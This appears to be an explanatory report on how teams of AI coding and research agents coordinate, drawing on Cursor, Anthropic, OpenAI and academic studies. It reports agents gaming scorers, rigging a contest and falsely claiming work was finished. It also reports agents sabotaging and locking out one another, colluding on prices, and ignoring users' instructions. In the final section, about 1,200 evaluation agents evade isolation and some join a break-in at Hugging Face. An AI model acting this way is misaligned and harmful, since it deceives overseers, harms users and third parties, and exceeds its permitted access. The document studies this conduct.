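Under optimistic concurrency control, any agent may read the file at any time, but a write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. Suppose the file is at version 7, and agents A and B both see that nobody is working on the browser's text layout. A claims the task, which creates version 8. B's claim is based on version 7, so it fails, and B has to read the file again and choose another task.

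No agent waits for a lock, and an agent that crashes can't block the file. Its claim stays in the file, though, so its task can still be orphaned.

Lin found this method simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks. They made small, safe changes for long periods without making progress. Optimistic concurrency settles which of two agents gets a task but doesn't affect which tasks they try to claim. The agents were also equals, and none was responsible for the browser as a whole. Lin's agents had nothing like the falling thresholds on Xu's task tokens, so they could leave a hard task on the list indefinitely.

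Lin adds that the agents were avoiding conflict with one another, and small changes are a good way to do that. If teammates change something relevant once an hour on average, a five-minute edit has a 92% chance of finishing undisturbed, compared with 2% for a four-hour edit.

### What locks and restarts cost

Lin doesn't compare the two methods on the same task, but Lyu and colleagues did, using pairs of language-model agents. In one test, agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty software version on a computer cluster, and agent B had to copy one of those services for a trial release. Without coordination, A listed the services before B's copy existed, and B read the faulty version before A repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the copy was faulty. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have been fine.

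With locks, each agent reserved everything it read, and both began by reading widely. Each then needed to change something the other had reserved, which caused a deadlock. The software cancelled B's work and made B start again. With optimistic concurrency, B finished its whole task, but the software then rejected the work because A had changed services that B had read.

Lyu and colleagues propose CoAgent, a system that notifies an agent when something it has read changes and leaves the agent to decide what to redo. B corrected the version in its copy and kept the rest. The table shows this test and the average speed over all ten pairs of tasks.

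| Method | Time in this test | Final state | Average speed, ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Correct | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | Wrong | About 1.5 |
| Locks | 53.1 seconds | Correct | 1.04 |
| Optimistic concurrency | 63.7 seconds | Correct | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Correct | 1.4 |

Uncoordinated agents reached a correct result in only 13% of trials. Locks led to an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Optimistic concurrency led to an average of 0.95 restarts per trial, which raised text token use to 1.83 times that of working one after the other. CoAgent's agents misjudged whether a change mattered in 5 of 100 trials.

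Lyu and colleagues chose every pair of tasks so that the agents would collide, so these figures show how serious a collision is, not how often one happens. Lin's agents also lost less when a write failed. They used optimistic concurrency to coordinate their claims, so an agent whose claim was rejected only had to read the file again, whereas B lost all its work.

### Each new role created a new bottleneck

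Lin's next design gave the agents different jobs. A planner decided what to build, an executor divided the plan among workers and made sure they completed it, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the slowest worker now held up the whole team. If each worker has a 5% chance of getting stuck in a given round, at least one gets stuck in 64% of rounds with 20 workers and in more than 99% with 100. The plan was also fixed for the whole round, so agents that headed in the wrong direction couldn't correct course until the next one.

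Lin therefore let the executor do the planning too, so it could start new tasks at any time without waiting for every worker. Lin later dropped the judge. The executor began to pause at random, stop running workers, write code itself and claim that the project was finished. Lin attributes this to the executor having too many jobs, including research, planning, supervision, code review and merging the workers' changes.

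Another role, the integrator, checked and combined the workers' changes. Hundreds of workers had to send their code through this one agent, and it became an obvious bottleneck. Lin tried changing its prompts, then removed it and let workers resolve conflicts themselves.

A rule about code quality caused a similar hold-up. Programmers save their work in batches called commits (unrelated to commitments to do a task). For a time, Lin required the code to be completely correct before every commit. A single typo could then stop the whole team, because no worker could save its changes until someone fixed it. Workers left their assigned tasks, and many of them tried to fix the same error at once (a mass duplicate commitment) and overwrote one another's changes.

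### Nested planners and isolated workers

Lin settled on a design in which a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It creates tasks and can hand a large part of the project to a subplanner, which can appoint subplanners of its own. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it sends a report to the planner that requested the task, including any concerns and unexpected findings.

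The agents no longer need to lock a shared list, because planners decide what the tasks are. This makes the team much less decentralized than the first one, although the root planner still has no information about whether a worker has taken a task, or which worker has it.

The team ran for about a week without human intervention and peaked at around 1,000 commits per hour. In an interview in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, roughly 300 per machine, and that most commits caused no conflicts. The browser, FastRender, had nearly 30,000 commits. Even if the agents made all of them in that week, they averaged under 180 an hour, far below the peak.

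The remaining contention was over hardware. Hundreds of agents were compiling the browser at once (turning its source code into something a computer can run), which overloaded the disks. A later run, with the browser split into many self-contained packages, was several times faster because agents spent much less time waiting for the compiler.

The final design also lets workers save code with small errors, on the assumption that another agent will soon fix them. Lin describes the error rate as small and constant but gives no figure. He suggests having an agent regularly clean up a separate copy of the code for release.

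### Did the browser work?

Two days after the first post, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) objected in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that Cursor had offered no evidence of a working browser. The blogger reported that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly.

A steady error rate can leave the code broken nearly all the time. Suppose one commit in 20 introduces an error and each error lasts for 60 commits. The code contains three errors on average, and only about 5% of commits are error-free. If each error lasted for only five commits, about 78% would be error-free. Lin told Willison that errors were fixed after a few commits, which is hard to reconcile with 100 failures in a row. But at the team's peak rate, 100 commits take only six minutes, so a few errors that were slow to fix could have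 made all 100 fail.

Cursor added build instructions within days, and Willison used them to get a working browser window. The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, slowly, but couldn't run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying that it "kind of works". Lin never intended it for everyday use.

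The blogger then built a simpler browser with a single agent. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million lines for FastRender. The projects aren't equivalent because a person guided the single agent and the browsers had different goals. Still, the comparison is a reason not to judge a team by how much code it writes.

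### Sixteen agents stuck on the same bug

In February 2026, Anthropic published Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes a smaller team that used locks and had no planner. Its 16 agents, running the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model, had to write a compiler for the C programming language that could build the Linux operating system.

Each agent had its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it added a text file named after the task to a shared folder, and deleted the file when it finished. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the program that kept the shared copy, forced the second to choose something else. Each lock covered one task, so an agent that was slow to release it didn't hold up everyone else, whereas Lin's agents had to queue for a single file even when they wanted different tasks.

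Carlini doesn't mention forgotten locks. But one agent accidentally shut itself down by stopping the program that kept it running, which could have left any task it had locked with no agent working on it.

The system worked well when there were hundreds of independent tests to pass, because each agent could pick a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent moved on to a different small open-source program and tried to get it to compile. But the kernel, the core of Linux, is one giant program. When the agents tried to compile it, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

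Better locks could have stopped the agents from overwriting one another, but the kernel build showed only one problem at a time, so 15 of the 16 agents would have had nothing to do.

Carlini split the work again with the help of GCC, an existing C compiler that was already known to build Linux correctly. The new test worked like this:

1. Compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
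2. If the resulting kernel works, the new compiler handled its share of the files correctly.
3. If it fails, switch some of those files back to GCC and try again to narrow down where the bug is.

Suppose the new compiler mishandles 20 of the kernel's files, and each agent uses it on a random 5% of all the kernel's files. An agent will get one bad file on average, and two agents that each get exactly one will have the same one only 5% of the time. If only one of an agent's 100 suspect files is bad, the agent can find it in about seven attempts by switching half of the remaining suspects to GCC each time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents needed further tests to find those pairs.

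The random choice gave each agent a different problem without the agents having to negotiate. It also required a correct compiler to test against, which most new software projects lack. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commenter who noted how often a human engineer had to redesign the tests and work around problems like this one.

Locks also failed to prevent some less obvious duplication. Agents often wrote new code for something the compiler could already do, so Carlini assigned one agent to find and merge the duplicates. When new features kept breaking old ones near the end of the project, Carlini introduced stricter checks on each commit. Lin had relaxed the checks instead, but with hundreds of agents, where any delay in saving code did much more harm.

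The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, although it relied on GCC for part of the start-up code on one of them. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those compiled by GCC, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off.

The developers of both projects reported on their own work and did not compare different team designs under the same conditions. Lin changed the models, prompts and instructions along with the team's structure, so it is hard to tell how much each redesign helped. Newer models have also replaced the ones used in both projects.

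### The old design under a new load

Cursor later compared an old and a new version of the team more closely, as Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Both versions had to recreate SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit. The table shows the results with Grok 4.5, the model with which the old version did worst.

| | Old team | New team |
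|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 before Lin stopped the run | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |
| Test queries answered correctly | Run stopped early | 80% after four hours |

The old team averaged more than one conflict per commit, although Lin had reported few conflicts while the team was building the browser. Some planners had unknowingly built the same thing in different ways, much as Xu's drones started duplicate plans when their subteams shared no members. Others knew about each other and kept reversing each other's changes. Agents also avoided changing the program's core code, similar to how the first team avoided hard tasks.

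Lin now requires planners to settle shared design questions before delegating and to record their decisions in documents the others can read. An agent may break the core code on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why. Other code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and the errors lead the agents working on that code to the comment.

The new team also has neutral agents that resolve merge conflicts, because workers tended either to overwrite the other agent's changes or to abandon their own. This brings back part of the integrator's job and undercuts Lin's earlier view that workers could handle conflicts themselves.

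The old team did better with the other three combinations of models, and its best run reached 77% after four hours. The new team scored between 73% and 85% at that point, and all its runs eventually passed every test. Lin changed many things at once, so the experiment is good evidence that the new version works better but can't show which changes were responsible.

### Sharing one workspace

In May 2026, 64 Claude agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that they began to interfere with one another within about two minutes. One agent ran a Git command that sets aside all unsaved changes, another ran one that brings them back, and then an agent ran one that discards them. Each command is reasonable for a programmer working alone, but these agents shared a workspace, so each command affected everyone's files.

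Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner instead divided the agents among four workspaces, 16 to each, and banned every Git command except those that save a specific file. The ban worked, whereas Lin's instructions about locks had not. This may be because an agent has to remember to release a lock, but can obey a ban without remembering to do anything later.

The translated code initially had about 16,000 compiler errors. At the start of the repair work, a program listed them and grouped them by package and file, and the agents received separate batches. The agents therefore had plenty of independent work and didn't have to claim it on a shared list. After 11 days, the new version passed Bun's existing tests on all six platforms. The work cost about $165,000, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

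### Is a team better than one agent?

Controlled tests of smaller teams have found only modest benefits. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that could delegate to up to 20 others. On randomly chosen programming projects, the teams passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the tests but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. A single agent given the same budget did at least as well.

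Teams helped more on hard projects, but this advantage shrank as the models improved, from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol spent longer checking its work when it worked alone. One agent could attempt each of these projects in a few hours, so the results are weak evidence about jobs that need hundreds of agents.

Teams also broke their own code more severely. In extended runs, 2 of 30 teams finished with a program that didn't compile, compared with none of 38 single agents. In one extra test, a main agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the Lua programming language and assigned each of the nine standard libraries to a different agent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide it. A single agent's version passed 76 tests that the team's version failed, and 69 of them depended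 on that access.

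## Swarms of identical models that make the same choice at once

Copies of a model can crowd onto one task even when there are many to choose from, unlike the 16 compiler agents that kept fixing the same bug, which had no other bug to work on. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a team of 30 agents, all running the same model, that started at the same moment with instructions to build a game. Each agent could create a branch (a separate line of work in the code repository) with any name, and 18 of the 30 chose "mvp-game-loop".

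The name suggests that most of the team had chosen the same first task, building a minimal playable version of the game. This is correlated choice, in which many agents make the same decision because they share a model, a prompt or information.

### The same idea at the same time

Anthropic saw agents make the same choices even when they could do almost anything. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another swarm, where agents could build whatever they thought impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by tracing rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

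Correlated choices do more damage when a resource is scarce. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,500 requests.

Any agent might send requests more often than the rest, because doing so should get more of its jobs through. But if every copy of a model does this at once, none of them gains. Computer networks often prevent this kind of congestion by making each machine wait a random time after a refusal before trying again. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but expects that how well it works will depend on the model and its instructions.

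Making the same choice can also benefit the agents at their customers' expense. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

Anthropic offers most of these cases as examples and doesn't compare them with people or with teams of different models. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test with 16 language models and a group of people. Both answered open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. When two copies of a model were rewarded for giving different answers, they still gave the same one 27% of the time on average, compared with 4% for pairs of people. When rewarded for matching,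 copies matched 72% of the time and people 31%.

The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but that doesn't help much if both copies think of the same obscure answer. Telling a model that it was playing against a copy of itself also made little difference.

### Why copies can't break a tie

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) uses two robots to illustrate the problem. They stand together between two charging bays, one to the left and one to the right, and each needs its own bay. If the robots are identical, any rule that sends one left also sends the other left.

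The drones searching for the hiker could usually avoid this because their different positions and batteries gave them different scores. But copies of a language model with the same prompt and record of the work all assign the same probability to any given answer, so they can choose differently only by chance. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) presents a proof that identical agents in this position cannot get the best result without randomness.

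Suppose the four drones are now copies with no differences at all, and each chooses one of the six places without hearing from the others. In general, if each of *n* agents picks task *k* with probability *pₖ*, the chance that at least one of them picks it is *1 − (1 − pₖ)ⁿ*. Adding up these chances over all *m* tasks gives the average number of tasks that get an agent. If the agents choose purely at random, every *pₖ* is 1/*m* and the average is

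*m × [1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ]*.

The table compares random choice with three alternatives. The 60% preference is the share of Anthropic's agents that chose the same branch name.

| How each drone chooses | Chance that all four go to different places | Places searched on average |
|---|---|---|
| By a fixed rule that is the same for all | 0% | 1 |
| Place 3 with a 60% chance, each other place with an 8% chance | 8% | 2.4 |
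| At random | 28% | 3.1 |
| By going to the place that matches its own number | 100% | 4 |

Larger teams waste more agents on duplicate work. Thirty agents choosing at random among 30 tasks would cover 19 of them on average. If each agent had a 60% chance of picking one particular task, they would cover only 11.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that random choice is the best that identical agents can do in a single step without communicating. For *n* agents and *m* tasks, the chance that they all choose differently is at most

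*(1 − 1/m) × (1 − 2/m) × … × (1 − (n − 1)/m)*,

which for four drones and six places is 28%. A better model or a cleverer shared prompt can't raise this limit.

A lock or a check on writes would stop more than one drone from claiming place 3, but the remaining drones would still have the same preferences as each other when they chose again. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, two agents had ten steps to collect eight targets. They could not exchange messages, and if both chose the same target, neither got it. Their prompts explained how to work out a division of the targets, but when those prompts were identical and the model used no randomness, only 1 run in 150 succeeded. The agents wasted about 80% of their steps.

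Calling the agents "A0" and "A1" raised the success rate to 92.7%, and calling them "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. Without the instructions for dividing the work, and still with no randomness, agents labeled "Leader" and "Follower" never completed the task.

Adding randomness worked less well than giving agents labels. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each token. At the highest temperature that Yuan and colleagues tried, agents with identical prompts succeeded in only 11% of runs. Ballestero and colleagues found that a higher temperature made copies of a model better at giving different answers but worse at giving the same answer.

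The order of a list can lead two agents to choose different targets. Yuan and colleagues showed the targets to one agent in reverse order, which raised the success rate of simple agents without the instructions for dividing work from 41% to 95%. But when both agents had to choose the same target, the same change cut their success rate from 97% to zero. Each agent tended to start from the top of its own list, so reversing one list helped only when the agents needed to choose different targets.

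Some stronger models do well in pairs. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of 13 models in single-round games without communication. In games that rewarded players for choosing differently from each other, several open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) scored close to the worst possible result. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly what two independent random players would get.

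Yuan and colleagues' proof implies that copies with no differences could not do that well. The experiment labeled the copies Player 1 and Player 2, and the stronger models may have used those labels to break the tie. Sinishaw and colleagues left the stronger models out of their games with four to six agents because of the cost. Most of the open-weight models that did play those games coordinated poorly, especially with three options instead of two.

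### Eighty agents build a game

Anthropic's later game-building experiments tested whether larger teams and newer models coordinate better. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tried five Claude models and three sets of instructions. One set told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams, and the third made one agent chief executive.

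To contribute code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that the team could merge into the main version. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the team merged and how much agents worked on the same files. An agent's code-sharing score is the share of each file that other agents wrote, averaged across files, with more weight on those where the agent wrote more. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, its score would be 0.18.

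| Model | Pull requests | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly unmerged in large teams | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly merged | The typical agent wrote nearly all of its own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Mostly merged | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 team opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 team opened 980, but few were merged into the main version. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. The share merged fell steeply as the teams grew from 10 to 80 agents. The different instructions made little difference.

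Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview largely avoided conflict by keeping to their own files. This is a reasonable way to organize some projects, and Lin deliberately isolated the workers in Cursor's later teams. But it works only if the pieces fit together without much discussion, which isn't true of the libraries in the Lua interpreter.

Sonnet 5 is the best evidence that newer models can share files and still get their work merged. But all the games were still bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players.

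Better models may also be more likely to make the same choice. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides. Agents on the less crowded side gained a point, and the others lost one. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rest ran the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On average, a single Pro agent scored 0.11 points more per round than the Flash-Lite agents, but when there were six Pro agents, each scored 0.33 points less.

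The choices of any two Pro agents had a correlation of about 0.24, compared with almost zero for Flash-Lite. Six agents that tend to make the same choice often become the majority and therefore lose. When all 11 agents ran Pro, they lost an average of 0.40 points per round, compared with 0.26 when they all ran Flash-Lite. Chong and colleagues ran each arrangement only one to three times, so this is early evidence from one pair of models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also reports that, in simulated financial markets, correlation between agents rose with capability.

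### Four copies and one missing fact

Anthropic also tested whether groups of copies could combine what they knew. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, but individual agents had extra facts that favoured the better one. After a discussion, the agents voted.

Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models chose it 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups failed either because agents didn't share information only they had, or because other agents stuck to the apparent consensus.

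More trust might have helped these groups, but it would also have made the agents easier to mislead. In another test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout regularly lied, and the agent could detect this only by noticing that the scout's reports contradicted the others. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Glinton and colleagues' simulated agents faced a similar trade-off when a false report could set off a cascade of beliefs.

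### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also conflict because people give them incompatible jobs. Anthropic set up three copies of the same model and told each to rewrite the same server program in a different language. None of the copies knew about the others at the start. They had four hours to work, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model.

Each agent was only following its instructions, but it kept finding its work undone. Whichever model they ran, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own versions and sabotaged the others' more and more aggressively. Cursor's planners had also kept reversing one another's changes, but Anthropic's agents escalated much further.

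Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up and refused to escalate.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many successful runs, the agents realized that their instructions conflicted, apologized, removed the harmful code they had written and asked a person to step in.

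The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this before they all agreed on a truce. On a real system, the lockout could have done damage before it was reversed. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action more quickly.

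A truce may also leave some users without what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents stopped following their users' instructions under an agreement the agents made among themselves.

Unlike Tambe's helicopter pilots, Anthropic's agents had no leader or common goal. They could not have satisfied all three instructions however they divided the work, so someone with authority over the server had to choose among them.

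### Forty-five agents look for software flaws

Copies of a model can work well together when there are many separate things to find. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new.

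For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents sections of the code to search. The table shows the results with Mythos Preview.

| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Text tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Text tokens per flaw | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the 15 projects | Assigned parts of the core code |

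The coordinating team used about four times as many text tokens, so the raw totals exaggerate its advantage. In addition, about half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, where the independent agents weren't supposed to look. The coordinating team used roughly 200,000 tokens for each core flaw it found, including the tokens it used searching elsewhere. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this measure.

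A fairer test would give 45 independent agents the same freedom and budget but no forum. Without that test, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from working together and how much from the freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, and the coordinating team missed nine that the independent agents found. An operator who has the resources to run both methods would benefit from doing so.

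The experiment shows that identical prompts don't always lead to identical work. The agents built their own tools and began to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. The forum probably helped, since an agent could see what others were doing and try something else. Mistakes also did little harm, because an agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil anyone else's work. The choice of model mattered a great deal too, as a coordinating team running Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

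### Does mixing models help?

Models from different companies are often wrong in the same way, so replacing copies of one model with a mix of models may not prevent shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% that random choice would give. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies.

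Models from different companies also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

Shared errors limit what a team can gain by voting. On 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Voting also can't help when every model is wrong, a limit that *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured across 67 models.

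Two models used as a check on each other face the same difficulty. If their chances of accepting a false claim are *p₁* and *p₂*, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both accept it is

*p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]*.

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this only to 8.2%.

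Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how correlated errors were between models from the same family and between models from different families. They used each model's internal activity to infer which claims it represented as true. Mixing families lowered the share of false claims that both models represented as true from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. Mixing families can bring in a less accurate model, which may cancel out the benefit of less correlated errors. Choosing more accurate models would help more than mixing families.

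Mixing different models has worked better on some tasks. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that eight agents running a mix of models beat the best single-model team by up to 14 percentage points on a logic test. Results for open-ended work conflict. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), mixed groups produced more varied ideas. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), mixed groups' output late in the runs was no more varied than that of single-family groups, though the study had only three mixed runs.

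Mixing different models may also make coordination harder. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed teams with teams of identical models. All six mixed teams coordinated less well, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, although most did better on the basic tasks. This may be because the models communicated and planned differently.

The best mix of models may depend on how scarce a resource is. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents decide repeatedly whether to use a resource that could serve only some of them at once. The agents ran very small language models that might fit on a device. Teams that mixed different models and adapted to past results often overloaded the resource when it could serve fewer than half the agents, but almost never when it could serve most of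 them.

When the resource was scarce, the best team was one whose members each chose at random, with the probability set to match the available capacity. Johnson calls these agents "identical", but real copies would lack the information to set that probability. Identical agents that adapted to past results did worst, because they could all make the same choice at once. Johnson's results therefore support using the right amount of randomness more than they support using copies.

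But giving agents a source of randomness isn't always enough. Chong and colleagues put a private random number in each agent's prompt, which the agent could use to choose a side. The Pro agents' choices matched a simple rule based on the number only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their choices became less correlated in two of the three team mixes where Chong and colleagues could measure this, but the Pro agents still gained no clear advantage.

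Giving agents different labels and instructions for dividing the work helped much more than mixing models. When Yuan and colleagues paired their simple agents with agents running another company's model, success rose from 41% to 53%. Two copies of the original model succeeded 99% of the time when they had the labels and instructions.

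## Twelve hundred agents on an unsanctioned message board

In July 2026, language-model agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI formed a large team that no one had planned. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared channel and used it as a message board. About 700 went on to join a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

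*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents worked together, using their messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI. OpenAI's agents had only their separate tasks, so they had to invent rules for working together, whereas Anthropic's game-building swarms started with a forum and a shared project.

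### How the team formed

About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had to break into a piece of test software in a specified way, but for many this was impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The stuck agents therefore shared an interest in getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway.

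The main board began when one stuck agent asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon had conventions for naming themselves, labelling questions and results, and replying to one another.

When the list of messages grew too long to read easily, one agent created a mailbox for its own replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time it spread. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 19,000 messages through mailboxes.

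The research model's training may have made its copies quick to cooperate. OpenAI says it trained the model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. When *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the incident, added a line telling agents that their training had taught them to collaborate, they contacted other agents much more often.

Small changes to instructions can greatly affect whether agents coordinate. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), one model's agents coordinated in all 50 runs when their instructions told them to check their workspace again before submitting, but in only 1 of 50 runs without that line.

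### A coordinator and "too many duplicate efforts"

Ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of notes so that it could continue the work after the founder's run ended.

The newcomer became a leading coordinator. It reasoned that the agents could form a broad coalition but were making "too many duplicate efforts", and it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. In one early case, it listed the parts of a job it would do, suggested parts for another agent and asked that agent not to duplicate work.

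Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. These figures are uncertain because they combine two ways of counting assignments.

The coordinator influenced more work than it assigned directly, because agents often passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator. But unlike the root planner in Cursor's team, it had no formal authority, and other agents could assign work too. Wijk and colleagues don't measure how much duplication the coordinator prevented.

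Agents also pressed one another to keep commitments. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task, then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent urged it to honour the commitment because the results could help hundreds of others, and the first agent apparently agreed. Levesque and colleagues' theory of joint intentions specifies what a committed member must do but includes no mechanism for making a reluctant member do it.

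### Rules that nothing enforced

The agents came to use four main terms to manage what they shared. An "owner" was responsible for an item. Agents wrote HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to object to a proposal, and STOP to tell others to stop. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) traces such terms to the human writing in the model's training data. These agents already knew the vocabulary, whereas Tambe had to write rules for teamwork by hand.

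A HOLD is like a lock, but these HOLDs were only messages. Each agent had to notice the rule and choose to follow it, as with the locks in Cursor's first team.

The LessWrong post *The agents used better integrity primitives* (2026) points out that the agents made their rules in response to failures. Tambe's developers had also added a rule after each failure in the helicopter simulator. The agents wrote their own rules within days, but the rules worked unevenly, as four episodes show.

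#### Taking over from a silent owner

One small group of agents relied on a shared item that agent B owned. The item vanished, and B didn't respond to messages. Agent D had a copy and tested it while waiting, but only B was supposed to replace the original (the "single writer" rule). In its reasoning, D asked, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?"

D faced the same doubt as the drone whose award of place 5 went unanswered, because it couldn't tell whether B had stopped working.

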